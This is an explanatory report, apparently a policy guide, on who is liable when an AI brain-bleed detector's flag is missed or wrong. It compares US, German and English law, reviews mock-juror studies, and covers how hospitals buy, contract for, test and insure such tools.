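These rules would help a patient obtain the detector's test results, but not every missed bleed would count as a defect. A maker that advertised 90 percent sensitivity could argue that nobody was entitled to expect 100 percent. The patient would have a stronger case with evidence that the tool's sensitivity had dropped to 70 percent after an update, and the disclosure rules might help the patient get that evidence.

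In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would probably have done little for a patient whose doctor had the final say. Berz explains that the proposal assumed that cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice raise no special difficulty, and she rejects that assumption.

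The AI Act adds duties for hospitals as "deployers" of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Under the original timetable, the requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including those on human oversight in Article 14, apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays that date to August 2028. On either timetable, these duties do not yet bind a hospital that uses a bleed detector.

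Once they do, a breach could support a claim for compensation in some countries. In Germany, a person who breaks a law designed to protect others can be liable for the resulting harm. German malpractice law already helps patients in other ways. If a court finds a gross treatment error of a kind that could cause the injury, it presumes that the error caused the injury. If the records do not show that staff took a necessary step, the court presumes that they did not take it.

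### England

English negligence law has the same basic elements as American law, but judges decide cases without juries. The main test for breach comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital was not negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted its practice as proper.

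*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the professional opinion must have a logical basis. The doctor in that case still won, but judges have occasionally used the principle to reject expert evidence. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a GP did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital, and the man turned out to have a bleed inside his skull. The courts found that although the risk was small, the possible harm was so serious that failing to refer him was not defensible. An early discharge from an emergency department is a close parallel.

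A court considering how a scan was read may first decide, as a question of fact, what the scan shows. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), a case about cervical smears, the judge first decided what was visible on the slides and then asked whether a competent screener could have treated them as negative. In a case about a missed bleed, the court could likewise use expert evidence to decide whether the blood was visible.

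Berz argues that English doctors have no general duty to follow an AI tool, even one that is more accurate than the average doctor. She says such a duty could arise only if the tool is lawful to use and suits the patient, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. The obvious body to endorse a tool is NICE, which publishes clinical guidance for England and has already assessed AI software for stroke. A doctor who departs from NICE guidance isn't automatically negligent but should be able to explain why.

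Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted that malpractice law would eventually require the use of superior diagnostic machines in some fields. She replies that a tool can beat the average doctor without being better than a particular doctor for a particular patient, and that a rule based on averages could harm patients whom the training data represent poorly. Her argument is persuasive for a tool that has not been tested locally, but weaker where a hospital has good subgroup results and knows how its own radiologists compare with the tool. Her requirement that the output be understandable is also strict, since an accurate warning can be worth acting on even when nobody can explain it, provided the response is as harmless as a second look at the scan.

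She treats reliance on workflow tools as riskier than reliance on tools meant to improve diagnosis. Software that sorts a radiology queue does not excuse a clinician who misses something, and treating low priority in the queue as a diagnosis would be a hard practice to defend under *Bolitho*.

Missing records can also affect an English claim. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence about noise more generously. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because the defendant had no duty to keep it. A hospital that deleted its detector's logs despite a clear duty to keep them would therefore risk having the court judge the patient's evidence more generously.

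England differs most from the United States in who pays. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, is liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution handles the claim through a state-backed scheme funded by its members. An NHS doctor doesn't normally pay damages personally, though the GMC can still investigate. Claims against makers fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old European directive. The EU's new directive doesn't apply in England, and it is still uncertain whether standalone software counts as a product there.

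### One missed bleed in three systems

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department at three in the morning with a headache after a fall. His scan shows a bleed, but the AI tool does not mark it. The emergency physician sees no marker and sends him home. At half past four the radiologist reaches the scan in the ordinary queue, finds the bleed and calls the department. Nobody can reach him by phone, and his wife finds him unconscious in the morning. He survives with a severe disability, which surgery before dawn would probably have prevented.

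| | United States (Eastbrook) | Germany | England (NHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Negligence by the emergency physician | Breach of the treatment contract, and negligence | Negligence by the trust's emergency physician |
| Main question | Would a competent physician have waited for the report? | The same, but a gross error reverses the burden of proof on causation | Would a responsible body of doctors have discharged him, and is their view logical? |
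| Hospital | Liable for an employee or apparent agent, and for its own failings | Liable for the people it uses to provide treatment | Liable for its employees |
| Maker | Probably pays nothing unless the patient proves a specific defect | Liable without fault if the tool is defective, with the new rules on evidence for newer products | Probably pays nothing, because the law on software is uncertain |
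| Who probably pays | The physician's insurer and the hospital or its insurer | The hospital or its liability insurer | NHS Resolution, for the trust |

In the United States, what each defendant pays can depend on how the jury divides the blame. If the jury awards $3 million and assigns 60 percent to the physician and 40 percent to the hospital for its own failings, their shares are $1.8 million and $1.2 million. Some states let the patient collect the full amount from either defendant, while others limit each defendant to its own share. If the physician's insurance stops at $1 million, whether the patient receives the other $800,000 could depend on the state's rule. A contract between Eastbrook and the vendor might later shift some of the hospital's loss to the vendor, but it would not reduce what the patient can claim.

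Some EU countries have different rules from Germany. In Sweden, the patient could claim from a patient insurance scheme that compensates avoidable injuries without proof of negligence.

The result would change in all three countries if the radiologist had also missed the bleed. The emergency physician could then argue that waiting for the report would have made no difference, because it would have come back normal. The patient would have to show that the radiologist should have seen the bleed. At Eastbrook, that claim would involve the night contractor and its insurer, and the hospital would share liability only if the contractor was its apparent agent or the hospital's own failings had contributed. In England, the position of an outside reading service would depend on its contract and on whether the trust's own duty to the patient extended to work it had outsourced.

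If Eastbrook's logs show that the same radiologist usually opens flagged scans within ten minutes, the patient can argue that a correct flag would have brought the diagnosis before he left the building, and that the tool's miss therefore contributed to his injury. In an American court, he would still have to show what was defective about the tool.

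## How jurors and judges assess a clinician who used AI

No US malpractice ruling has yet shown how a jury would treat a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag. Researchers have instead run vignette experiments, mostly with members of the public. The results also matter for claims that settle out of court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that both sides consider what a jury would probably have decided when they settle.

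### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or five times that amount. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in all four versions the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded 704, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

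Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, recruited in 2023, and extended it to Germany. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether a doctor fell below the standard of care. The researchers recruited 248 physicians from four academic hospitals to stand in for these experts. They also surveyed 1,358 German lay people to see whether any difference between the physicians and the Americans came from nationality or profession.

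| AI recommends | Physician | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

*Mean rating of the physician's decision; a higher figure means a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability.*

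All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected a recommendation for standard care. That fits the grid by Price, Gerke and Cohen, but the ratings for nonstandard recommendations don't. The grid favours the physician who rejects nonstandard advice, whereas the 2020 American group rated the one who accepted it slightly higher.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that lay people weigh both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician followed the tool. Individual participants appeared to consider both factors, rather than dividing into one group that favored following the AI and another that favored standard care. The ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, and 77 percent of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale.

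Every version in this design ends in harm, so the tool proved wrong when the physician accepted its advice and right when the physician rejected it. Some of the penalty for rejecting advice may therefore reflect hindsight, since the physician could not have known beforehand whether the advice was right.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern is similar, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, or the two recruitment panels may have supplied different sorts of people. The researchers also report that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable. However, their test treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the Americans that was about 0.8 of a point, which is larger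 than the study's main finding, the 0.7-point gap for standard advice. The test therefore rules out a large difference for nonstandard advice, but not one that could matter in a close case.

The German physicians were the most lenient group, with ratings about two-thirds of a point above the American public's. They rated acceptance of the tool's advice the same whether the dose was standard or not. The researchers think the physicians also weighed both factors, but the statistical interaction expected if they did was not significant in this sample. The figures fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that the physicians favoured following the tool, and a sample of 248 is too small to distinguish between the two. Hospital doctors who volunteer for a survey may also judge differently from specialists with experience of giving evidence. None of the samples consisted of judges, who decide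 these cases in England and have the final say in Germany.

### When the tool finds what the radiologist missed

Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question with one right answer, unlike the choice of a dose, where a physician has more than one defensible option. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested a question of the first kind in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Their 1,334 participants were US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and the other 682 read about a missed lung cancer.

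Each participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random, and answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient. Two of the versions gave an error rate for the tool. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged scans that turn out to be normal, and the *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged scans that turn out to contain the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

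| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who sided against the radiologist for missing the bleed was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found it than when no AI was used. If the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly finds "could be worse" than missing it with no AI.

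Tobia and colleagues advise that accepting an AI recommendation reduces liability, but their chemotherapy experiments compared accepting it only with rejecting it, and they say they have no evidence about physicians who never had a tool. The radiology cases included a group with no AI. Compared with that group, disagreeing with the tool increased blame, but agreeing with it did not reduce blame. If the same is true of treatment, a physician who accepts AI advice avoids extra blame that exists only because the hospital bought the tool.

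Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. Support for the patient fell by 24 points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the lung-cancer case, support fell by about 6 and 7 points, and with roughly 136 people in each version, chance alone could produce differences of that size. The researchers suggest that people may have judged one outcome more severe than the other. Until someone repeats the experiment with other conditions, the evidence that disclosure helps the defence is good for a missed bleed but weak for a missed cancer.

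### What an error rate should tell a juror

Someone who hears that the software flagged the bleed may assume that it rarely raises false flags. At Eastbrook, 64 percent of the flags are false, so the radiologists should reject 485 of the 755 they get in a year. If they rejected all 485 and mistakenly rejected 32 correct flags, the number in the earlier calculation, about 94 percent of their rejections would be right. A jury would hear about one of the 32 mistakes, but it would not hear about the 485 correct rejections unless a lawyer presented the figures.

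If most of the AI's flags are false, rejecting one is a normal part of a radiologist's job and isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. The jury can then concentrate on whether a competent radiologist who looked properly would have seen this particular bleed. A high rate of false flags doesn't excuse a radiologist who never took a second look.

Radiologists who work with such tools seem to reject flags readily. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 2 agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Jurors may see a radiologist who rejects a flag as defying a warning, even though most of the radiologist's colleagues could be doing the same every day.

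The false omission rate is easier to misuse because bleeds are rare. Even a program that never flagged anything would be right about 97 percent of the time. A defence lawyer could still tell the jury that the bleed was also missed by a tool that is correct on about 99.7 percent of the Eastbrook scans it leaves unmarked. Sensitivity is the better figure here. The tool catches 90 percent of bleeds, so one that it misses is among the 10 percent that are hardest for the software to detect. Such a bleed may also be hard for a person to see, though software can fail for reasons that would not affect a radiologist, such as an unfamiliar scanner. The 16-point fall in blame after jurors were told of a 1 percent false omission rate may be larger than the figure justifies.

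Bernstein and colleagues instead suggest that hearing about the AI's imperfection may prime people to forgive a radiologist's perceptual error. A further experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling some participants that 5 percent of the tool's flags are false and others that 80 percent are. The 5 percent group should judge the radiologist much more harshly if people weigh the figure as evidence, but the two groups should respond alike if the mere mention of error makes people forgiving.

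A court would also need the hospital's own rate, because a rate from a busy trauma centre would make Eastbrook's flags seem more trustworthy than they are. If the hospital has never audited its tool, it has no local rate to offer, and the radiologist loses what may be her most useful evidence.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein, Baird and others next tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects blame, in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The patient has a CT scan to rule out bleeding before treatment with t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flags bleeding on the scan, but the radiologist reports none, and the drug causes irreversible brain damage.

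In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist read it twice. The 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the abstract's figures work out to 41 percent.

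The single-reading result is very close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier brain-bleed case, which makes both more believable. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the two-reading result is nearly the same as the result without AI. This is encouraging, but the two results come from different experiments, because the newer one had no version without AI.

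The radiologist who read twice, unlike the other, looked more than once and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. Participants may have rewarded the extra effort or the independent opinion. A version of the study in which the radiologist reads twice, both times after seeing the flag, would help to show which. The answer would affect what a hospital should do, since it can easily ask for a second look but would have to change its software to hide the flag until the first reading is complete.

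Eastbrook's radiologist sees the marker on the worklist before she opens the scan, so the hospital's arrangement resembles the one that attracted more blame. The hospital could hide the marker until she has recorded a first impression. She would then need a second look mainly when the marker and her impression disagreed, which would be around 500 scans a year on the figures above. A time-stamped first impression would also be evidence that she had formed her own judgement. Her first impression would not be fully blind, because a scan's move up the queue would already hint at the marker.

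According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues accept that two readings may take longer, but argue that the first would keep the radiologist from anchoring on the AI's answer and so presumably improve accuracy. Their experiment provides evidence about blame but can't confirm a gain in accuracy, because the radiologist was wrong in both versions. It also doesn't show whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed as well.

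Research on when people blame hospitals gives some support to the idea that a physician's independent assessment matters. Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that people held a hospital more responsible for harm, and were more inclined to sue, when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. The reaction was milder when the physician combined the AI's output with an independent assessment. In the other arrangements studied, the physician either reviewed what the AI had already produced or played only a limited part in overseeing it.

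### Who else people blame

The American experiments all found that a clinician looks worse after overruling a tool that turns out to be right. A German study, *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), found almost no such effect. It analysed the answers of 1,653 people, who each read one of 16 versions of a story about breast cancer screening. The versions differed in whether the adviser was an AI system or a human colleague, whether the advice was right, and whether the physician followed it. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6.

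When the diagnosis was wrong, the physician's responsibility score hardly differed between following bad AI advice and overruling good AI advice. When the adviser was a human colleague, the score was slightly higher for overruling good advice (5.23) than for following bad advice (4.97). The physician's score also did not depend on whether the error was a missed tumour or a false alarm. This adds to the radiology experiments, which tested only missed findings, because a radiologist can also harm a patient by accepting a false alarm.

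The findings may conflict because the studies asked different questions. Someone can hold a physician fully responsible for a diagnosis without thinking the physician was careless, and a malpractice case depends on carelessness. The physician's scores also averaged above 5 on a scale that stops at 6, which left little room for a penalty to appear. German lay people did penalize the physician when Tacconelli and colleagues asked about reasonableness, but only for rejecting standard advice. The experiments that asked about the duty of care are the better guide to an American lawsuit.

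Krügel and colleagues found much larger differences for the other parties. The tool's developers scored 3.56 when the physician followed wrong AI advice and 1.14 when the physician overruled correct advice. Hospital management scored 3.19 when bad advice came from an AI system and 2.37 when it came from a colleague. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often named developers and institutions.

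The participants also gave the AI system itself a score of 2.72 for its wrong advice, although no court can order software to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among a victim, the company that deployed a generative AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The cases were not clinical. One involved a fake kidnapping, and another involved a loss of data.

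About 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear any and asked them to divide the fault again. Participants moved some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In a third round, some participants learned of a legal rule under which a small change in percentages could eliminate the victim's compensation or make one defendant liable for all of it. Few changed their division much, and those who did gave reasons other than the rule.

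A radiologist is the user of her hospital's tool, so if jurors in a malpractice trial behaved similarly, they could shift the software's share of the blame onto her. Blaming the user could also hurt the patient. If the man with a headache had insisted on leaving Eastbrook's emergency department, a jury might assign him some of the fault, and under strict contributory negligence even 1 percent would bar him from compensation. The clinical experiments can't show how likely such shifts in blame are, because participants judged one defendant at a time.

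### From written cases to a courtroom

Participants in these experiments read a short case and answered alone, whereas jurors in a trial would see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who studied malpractice suits, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. The AI's flag may add little to the blame if the bleed looks obvious to everyone in court, but the patient's lawyer would rely on the flag much more if the bleed is faint.

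Jurors would also hear from opposing experts. One might testify that 64 percent of the flags were false, and the other that a false flag requires only a minute of extra attention. Tobia and colleagues list the absence of such testimony as a limitation of their study. In a mock-jury experiment described in *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed a weak expert's flaws helped jurors respond to the quality of the science, partly by making their deliberation more productive. Error rates might therefore affect jurors differently after two experts had argued about them and the jury had discussed the argument.

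Deliberation could also magnify the differences. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the population that Bernstein and colleagues sampled for the brain-bleed case, at least seven jurors would start on the patient's side in 56 percent of juries when no AI was used. That share rises to 92 percent if the AI found the bleed, and falls to 36 percent if the jury also learns that half the AI's flags are false. If juries tended to follow their first majority, a seemingly small shift in individual opinion would decide many cases. These percentages are not forecasts of verdicts, because real juries may need unanimity or a large majority, and jurors do change their minds.

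The cases at least resemble common radiology claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that a 30-year analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases found diagnostic errors in 71.3 percent of radiology claims, compared with 27.6 percent in other specialties. But most malpractice claims settle, and an insurer deciding what to offer has to consider more than how the radiologist's conduct will look. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment decision had caused the harm, whereas in a real claim over a missed bleed, the two sides might disagree about whether the error caused the harm.

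None of these experiments tested the decision that most exposes Eastbrook to liability, in which an emergency physician sends a patient home because no red marker has appeared. The closest was the version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. The AI's failure to flag the bleed did not hurt the radiologist's case, but that radiologist had read the scan, and jurors might be much less forgiving of a physician who had only looked for a marker.

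## Approving, buying and insuring a tool

Eastbrook's emergency physicians see the red marker because someone chose to show it to them when setting up the tool. Hospitals make most choices of this kind while deciding whether to buy a tool and on what terms. They also have more influence over the vendor at that point than they will until the contract is due for renewal.

### From the request to the yearly review

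The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) covers a purchase from the first request to the tool's retirement. The council is an industry coalition best known for cybersecurity work. This table adapts the guide's steps to Eastbrook and moves local validation (testing on the hospital's own patients and equipment) ahead of the contract.

| Step | Who decides | Choices | Record |
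|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of radiology, as the tool's sponsor | Look for an AI tool, solve the problem another way, or do nothing | The problem, the intended users and the alternatives |
| Risk rating | Clinical safety officer | Low, medium, high or critical | The rating and the reason for it |
| Committee review | AI committee | Proceed, proceed with conditions, or reject | Evidence seen, objections, and a named person for each condition |
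| Local validation | Senior radiologist | Pass, pass for some scanners or patients, or fail | Pass marks dated before the test, then the results |
| Contract | Chief executive, advised by lawyers | Sign, negotiate further or walk away | The signed terms, and any the vendor refused |
| Pilot | Heads of radiology and emergency medicine | Expand, change the set-up or stop | Logs, staff comments and missed bleeds |
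| Approval | AI committee and chief medical officer | Go live, go live with limits, or refuse | A signed form naming the version, the users and the stopping threshold |
| Scheduled review | AI committee | Keep, restrict, renegotiate or retire | New audit results and the decision |

The person requesting a tool should describe the problem before naming a product. If Eastbrook's problem is that head CTs wait too long at night, paying the remote service to report them faster might solve it without any software. The committee can compare that option with buying software only if someone has priced both.

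The council's guide rates decision support as medium impact when clinicians make the final decision and review every output, and lists AI-driven triage systems as high impact. High is the better rating here because an emergency physician may act on the marker before a radiologist reads the scan, though a vendor could argue for medium since a radiologist does read every scan. Under the guide's sample contract terms, the vendor of a high-impact tool must revalidate the model at least once a year.

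The committee can be an existing one. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025, suggests including executives, clinicians, specialists in IT, safety, privacy and regulation, and representatives of staff and patients. CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies. Eastbrook's committee needs an emergency physician and a radiologist because both departments use the marker.

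The council's guide puts the contract before local testing. A hospital that follows this order commits itself before it knows how well the tool works on its own patients. It can avoid this by first signing a short evaluation agreement that permits only testing. Testing would still take two radiologists a total of 130 hours if each read Eastbrook's 300 known bleeds and 1,000 other scans at three minutes a scan. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise asking whether the vendor will help to validate the tool on a representative sample. If the vendor helps, the hospital should choose the scans and withhold the answers until the tool has processed them.

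Eastbrook's pilot has to include night shifts. The hospital could begin by showing the marker only to radiologists, and add the emergency department's screens later if there is a good reason. It should also set an end date, since a pilot without one can become permanent without anyone approving it.

The council's guide makes the heads of information security and compliance accountable for the scheduled review. Its chart has them consult the tool's business owner, the IT department and the privacy officer, but does not list clinical leaders. Such a review could confirm that the tool is secure and its paperwork complete, yet miss a fall in its sensitivity. Eastbrook's senior radiologist should therefore present fresh audit results early enough for the hospital to give notice before the contract renews.

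### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American acute-care hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reported that 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a health system.

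*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives newer federal figures. In 2024, 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74 percent had tested some for bias. The shares that had tested all or most of their models were 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias, up from 63 and 44 percent in 2023. Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures, so they probably also describe hospitals that tested most of their models.

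| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

*The breakdown appears to count hospitals that tested or monitored all or most of their models.*

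Accuracy testing varies much more with system membership than with hospital size. The gap is 35 percentage points between system and independent hospitals, but only 9 between the largest and smallest hospitals. Part of the larger gap may come from the wording of the survey question, which covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A small member hospital could truthfully answer yes if a large hospital in its system had run the test, even though the result would not show how the tool performs on the small hospital's own scanner.

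Each hospital's answers also depend on what one person knew, usually the chief information officer. Fifteen percent didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and only about 3 percent said it had tested none. It isn't always clear who would know, since three-quarters of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. The survey covered models whose output appears in the patient record system, so it may have missed many imaging tools.

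Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives a more favourable figure, with 92 percent of organisations evaluating outside vendors' tools before use. But it covered only 25 health system executives, and "evaluate" could mean anything from formal test cases to a limited pilot.

Some hospitals see too few bleeds to measure a bleed detector's sensitivity, even if they have the staff. A rural hospital that scans 500 heads a year would see about 15 bleeds at Eastbrook's rate. If the tool detected 14 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 99 percent. Such a hospital would do better to pool its scans with those of similar hospitals, and use its own small sample to check that scans reach the tool and results come back.

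### Contract terms that decide who can oversee the tool

A hospital can oversee a tool only as far as the contract lets it see what the software is doing. The sample clauses in the council's guide are a good starting point, but they have gaps that Eastbrook would need to fill.

**Access to logs.** The sample clauses give the hospital ownership of all outputs and a right to audit the vendor's systems, security and data handling on 30 days' notice, but they mention system logs only as part of the response to an incident. Eastbrook needs routine access to a record of when the tool received each scan, when the result came back, which version produced it and the underlying score. Without these records, its auditors could not tell whether a delay was due to the radiologist or the connection.

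**Notice of updates.** The vendor must describe planned changes 30 days ahead, and the hospital can test, delay or reject them. Eastbrook sees too few bleeds in a month to show whether a new version is worse, so it should keep the scans from its first validation and run each new version on them. Many hospitals may not even have the right to ask for a new test. Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a press release about a market-research survey, claims that six in ten AI contracts require no formal revalidation after a significant update. The source is weak, but a hospital can easily check its own contracts.

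**Performance guarantees.** The sample clause guarantees a minimum "accuracy", which is a poor measure for a rare condition. Eastbrook's tool is right about 94.9 percent of the time, so it would narrowly fail a guarantee of 95 percent, while software that never flagged anything would pass. The contract should instead set minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and specify the scans and reference standard used to measure them. It should also include a remedy if the tool falls below those minimums. In the sample, the vendor owes the hospital a credit if the system is unavailable too often, but not if the tool is inaccurate.

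**Indemnity clauses and caps.** In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to bear another's losses from claims. In the sample, the vendor covers claims arising from the tool's outputs if the hospital used it properly, and the hospital covers claims arising from use that breaks the instructions. These terms could favor the vendor in the case of the patient whom Eastbrook's emergency physician sent home because there was no marker. The vendor could point to its warning about missing markers, refuse to pay the hospital, and demand that the hospital cover the vendor's own losses if the patient sued both. Eastbrook could ask the vendor to list the emergency department's screens as a permitted use. If the vendor refused, Eastbrook would have good reason to reconsider showing the marker there at all.

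A cap limits the total that the vendor can owe. The guide warns against inappropriate caps on damages for patient harm, yet its sample has no exception for it. The sample lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality or data security, violations of privacy law, infringement of intellectual property, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Suppose a hospital has to pay a patient $1.2 million, and the vendor has promised to indemnify it but capped its liability at the annual fee of $100,000. The hospital would recover at most a twelfth of its loss from the vendor.

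Small providers can't always negotiate such terms. A CHAI presentation to community health centres, published by their New York association, CHCANYS, lists limited negotiating power with vendors among the centres' difficulties. If a hospital can secure only two terms, notice of updates and a record for each scan are probably the best choices. The hospital may be able to insure against some of the financial loss, but it can't rely on insurance to detect that the tool has stopped working.

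### What insurance covers

A malpractice policy generally covers claims that a clinician provided negligent care, whatever equipment the clinician used. A radiologist who misses a bleed after rejecting an AI tool's correct flag would normally have the same cover as one who had no tool. Cover is less clear for claims about the hospital's own decisions and promises, and depends on the wording of its insurance policies.

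Liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it agreed to it in a contract. If Eastbrook agreed to indemnify the vendor, it might have to pay any resulting claim from its own funds. Its insurer should therefore see the indemnity clause before anyone signs the contract. A claim that the hospital chose or maintained the software carelessly may also go uncovered if the malpractice insurer treats it as a technology failure and the technology insurer excludes bodily injury.

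Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for the industry. The exclusions would apply to a note-writing tool but should not apply to a detector that only switches a marker on or off. General liability is separate from malpractice cover, but a hospital should check both for such wording. Many malpractice policies are "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when the patient claims is the one that applies. An exclusion added at renewal could therefore remove cover for a misread scan from the year before, if the patient had not yet claimed.

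With so few AI malpractice cases from which to set a price, an underwriter can instead ask how the hospital controls the risk: which tools it uses, whether a clinician reviews each output, who tested the tools locally, and what the vendor has promised. Eastbrook should answer from its inventory and not from memory, because an insurer may be able to contest a claim if the application was materially wrong. It should also get written answers to four questions of its own:

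- Does the policy cover harm from a tool used outside its authorised purpose?
- Does it cover the hospital for choosing, configuring or failing to monitor software?
- Does it cover indemnities given to vendors?
- Does the night contractor's policy cover its radiologists when they use Eastbrook's tool?

A vendor's indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, so the hospital should ask for an insurance certificate showing the vendor's limits and compare them with the size of a serious brain-injury claim.

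### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

An insurer or a patient may want outside evidence that a hospital manages its tools well. The Joint Commission now offers a certificate, based on the guidance it wrote with CHAI. The guidance has seven elements:

1. **Policies and governance.** A formal structure, led by someone with technical expertise, oversees AI tools and keeps the hospital's board informed.
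2. **Privacy and transparency.** The hospital protects patients' data, tells them when AI directly affects their care where appropriate, and obtains consent where relevant.
3. **Data security.** It encrypts data, controls access and limits what vendors may do with exported data.
4. **Quality monitoring.** It asks vendors how they tested a tool, then keeps checking it, most often if the tool informs clinical decisions.
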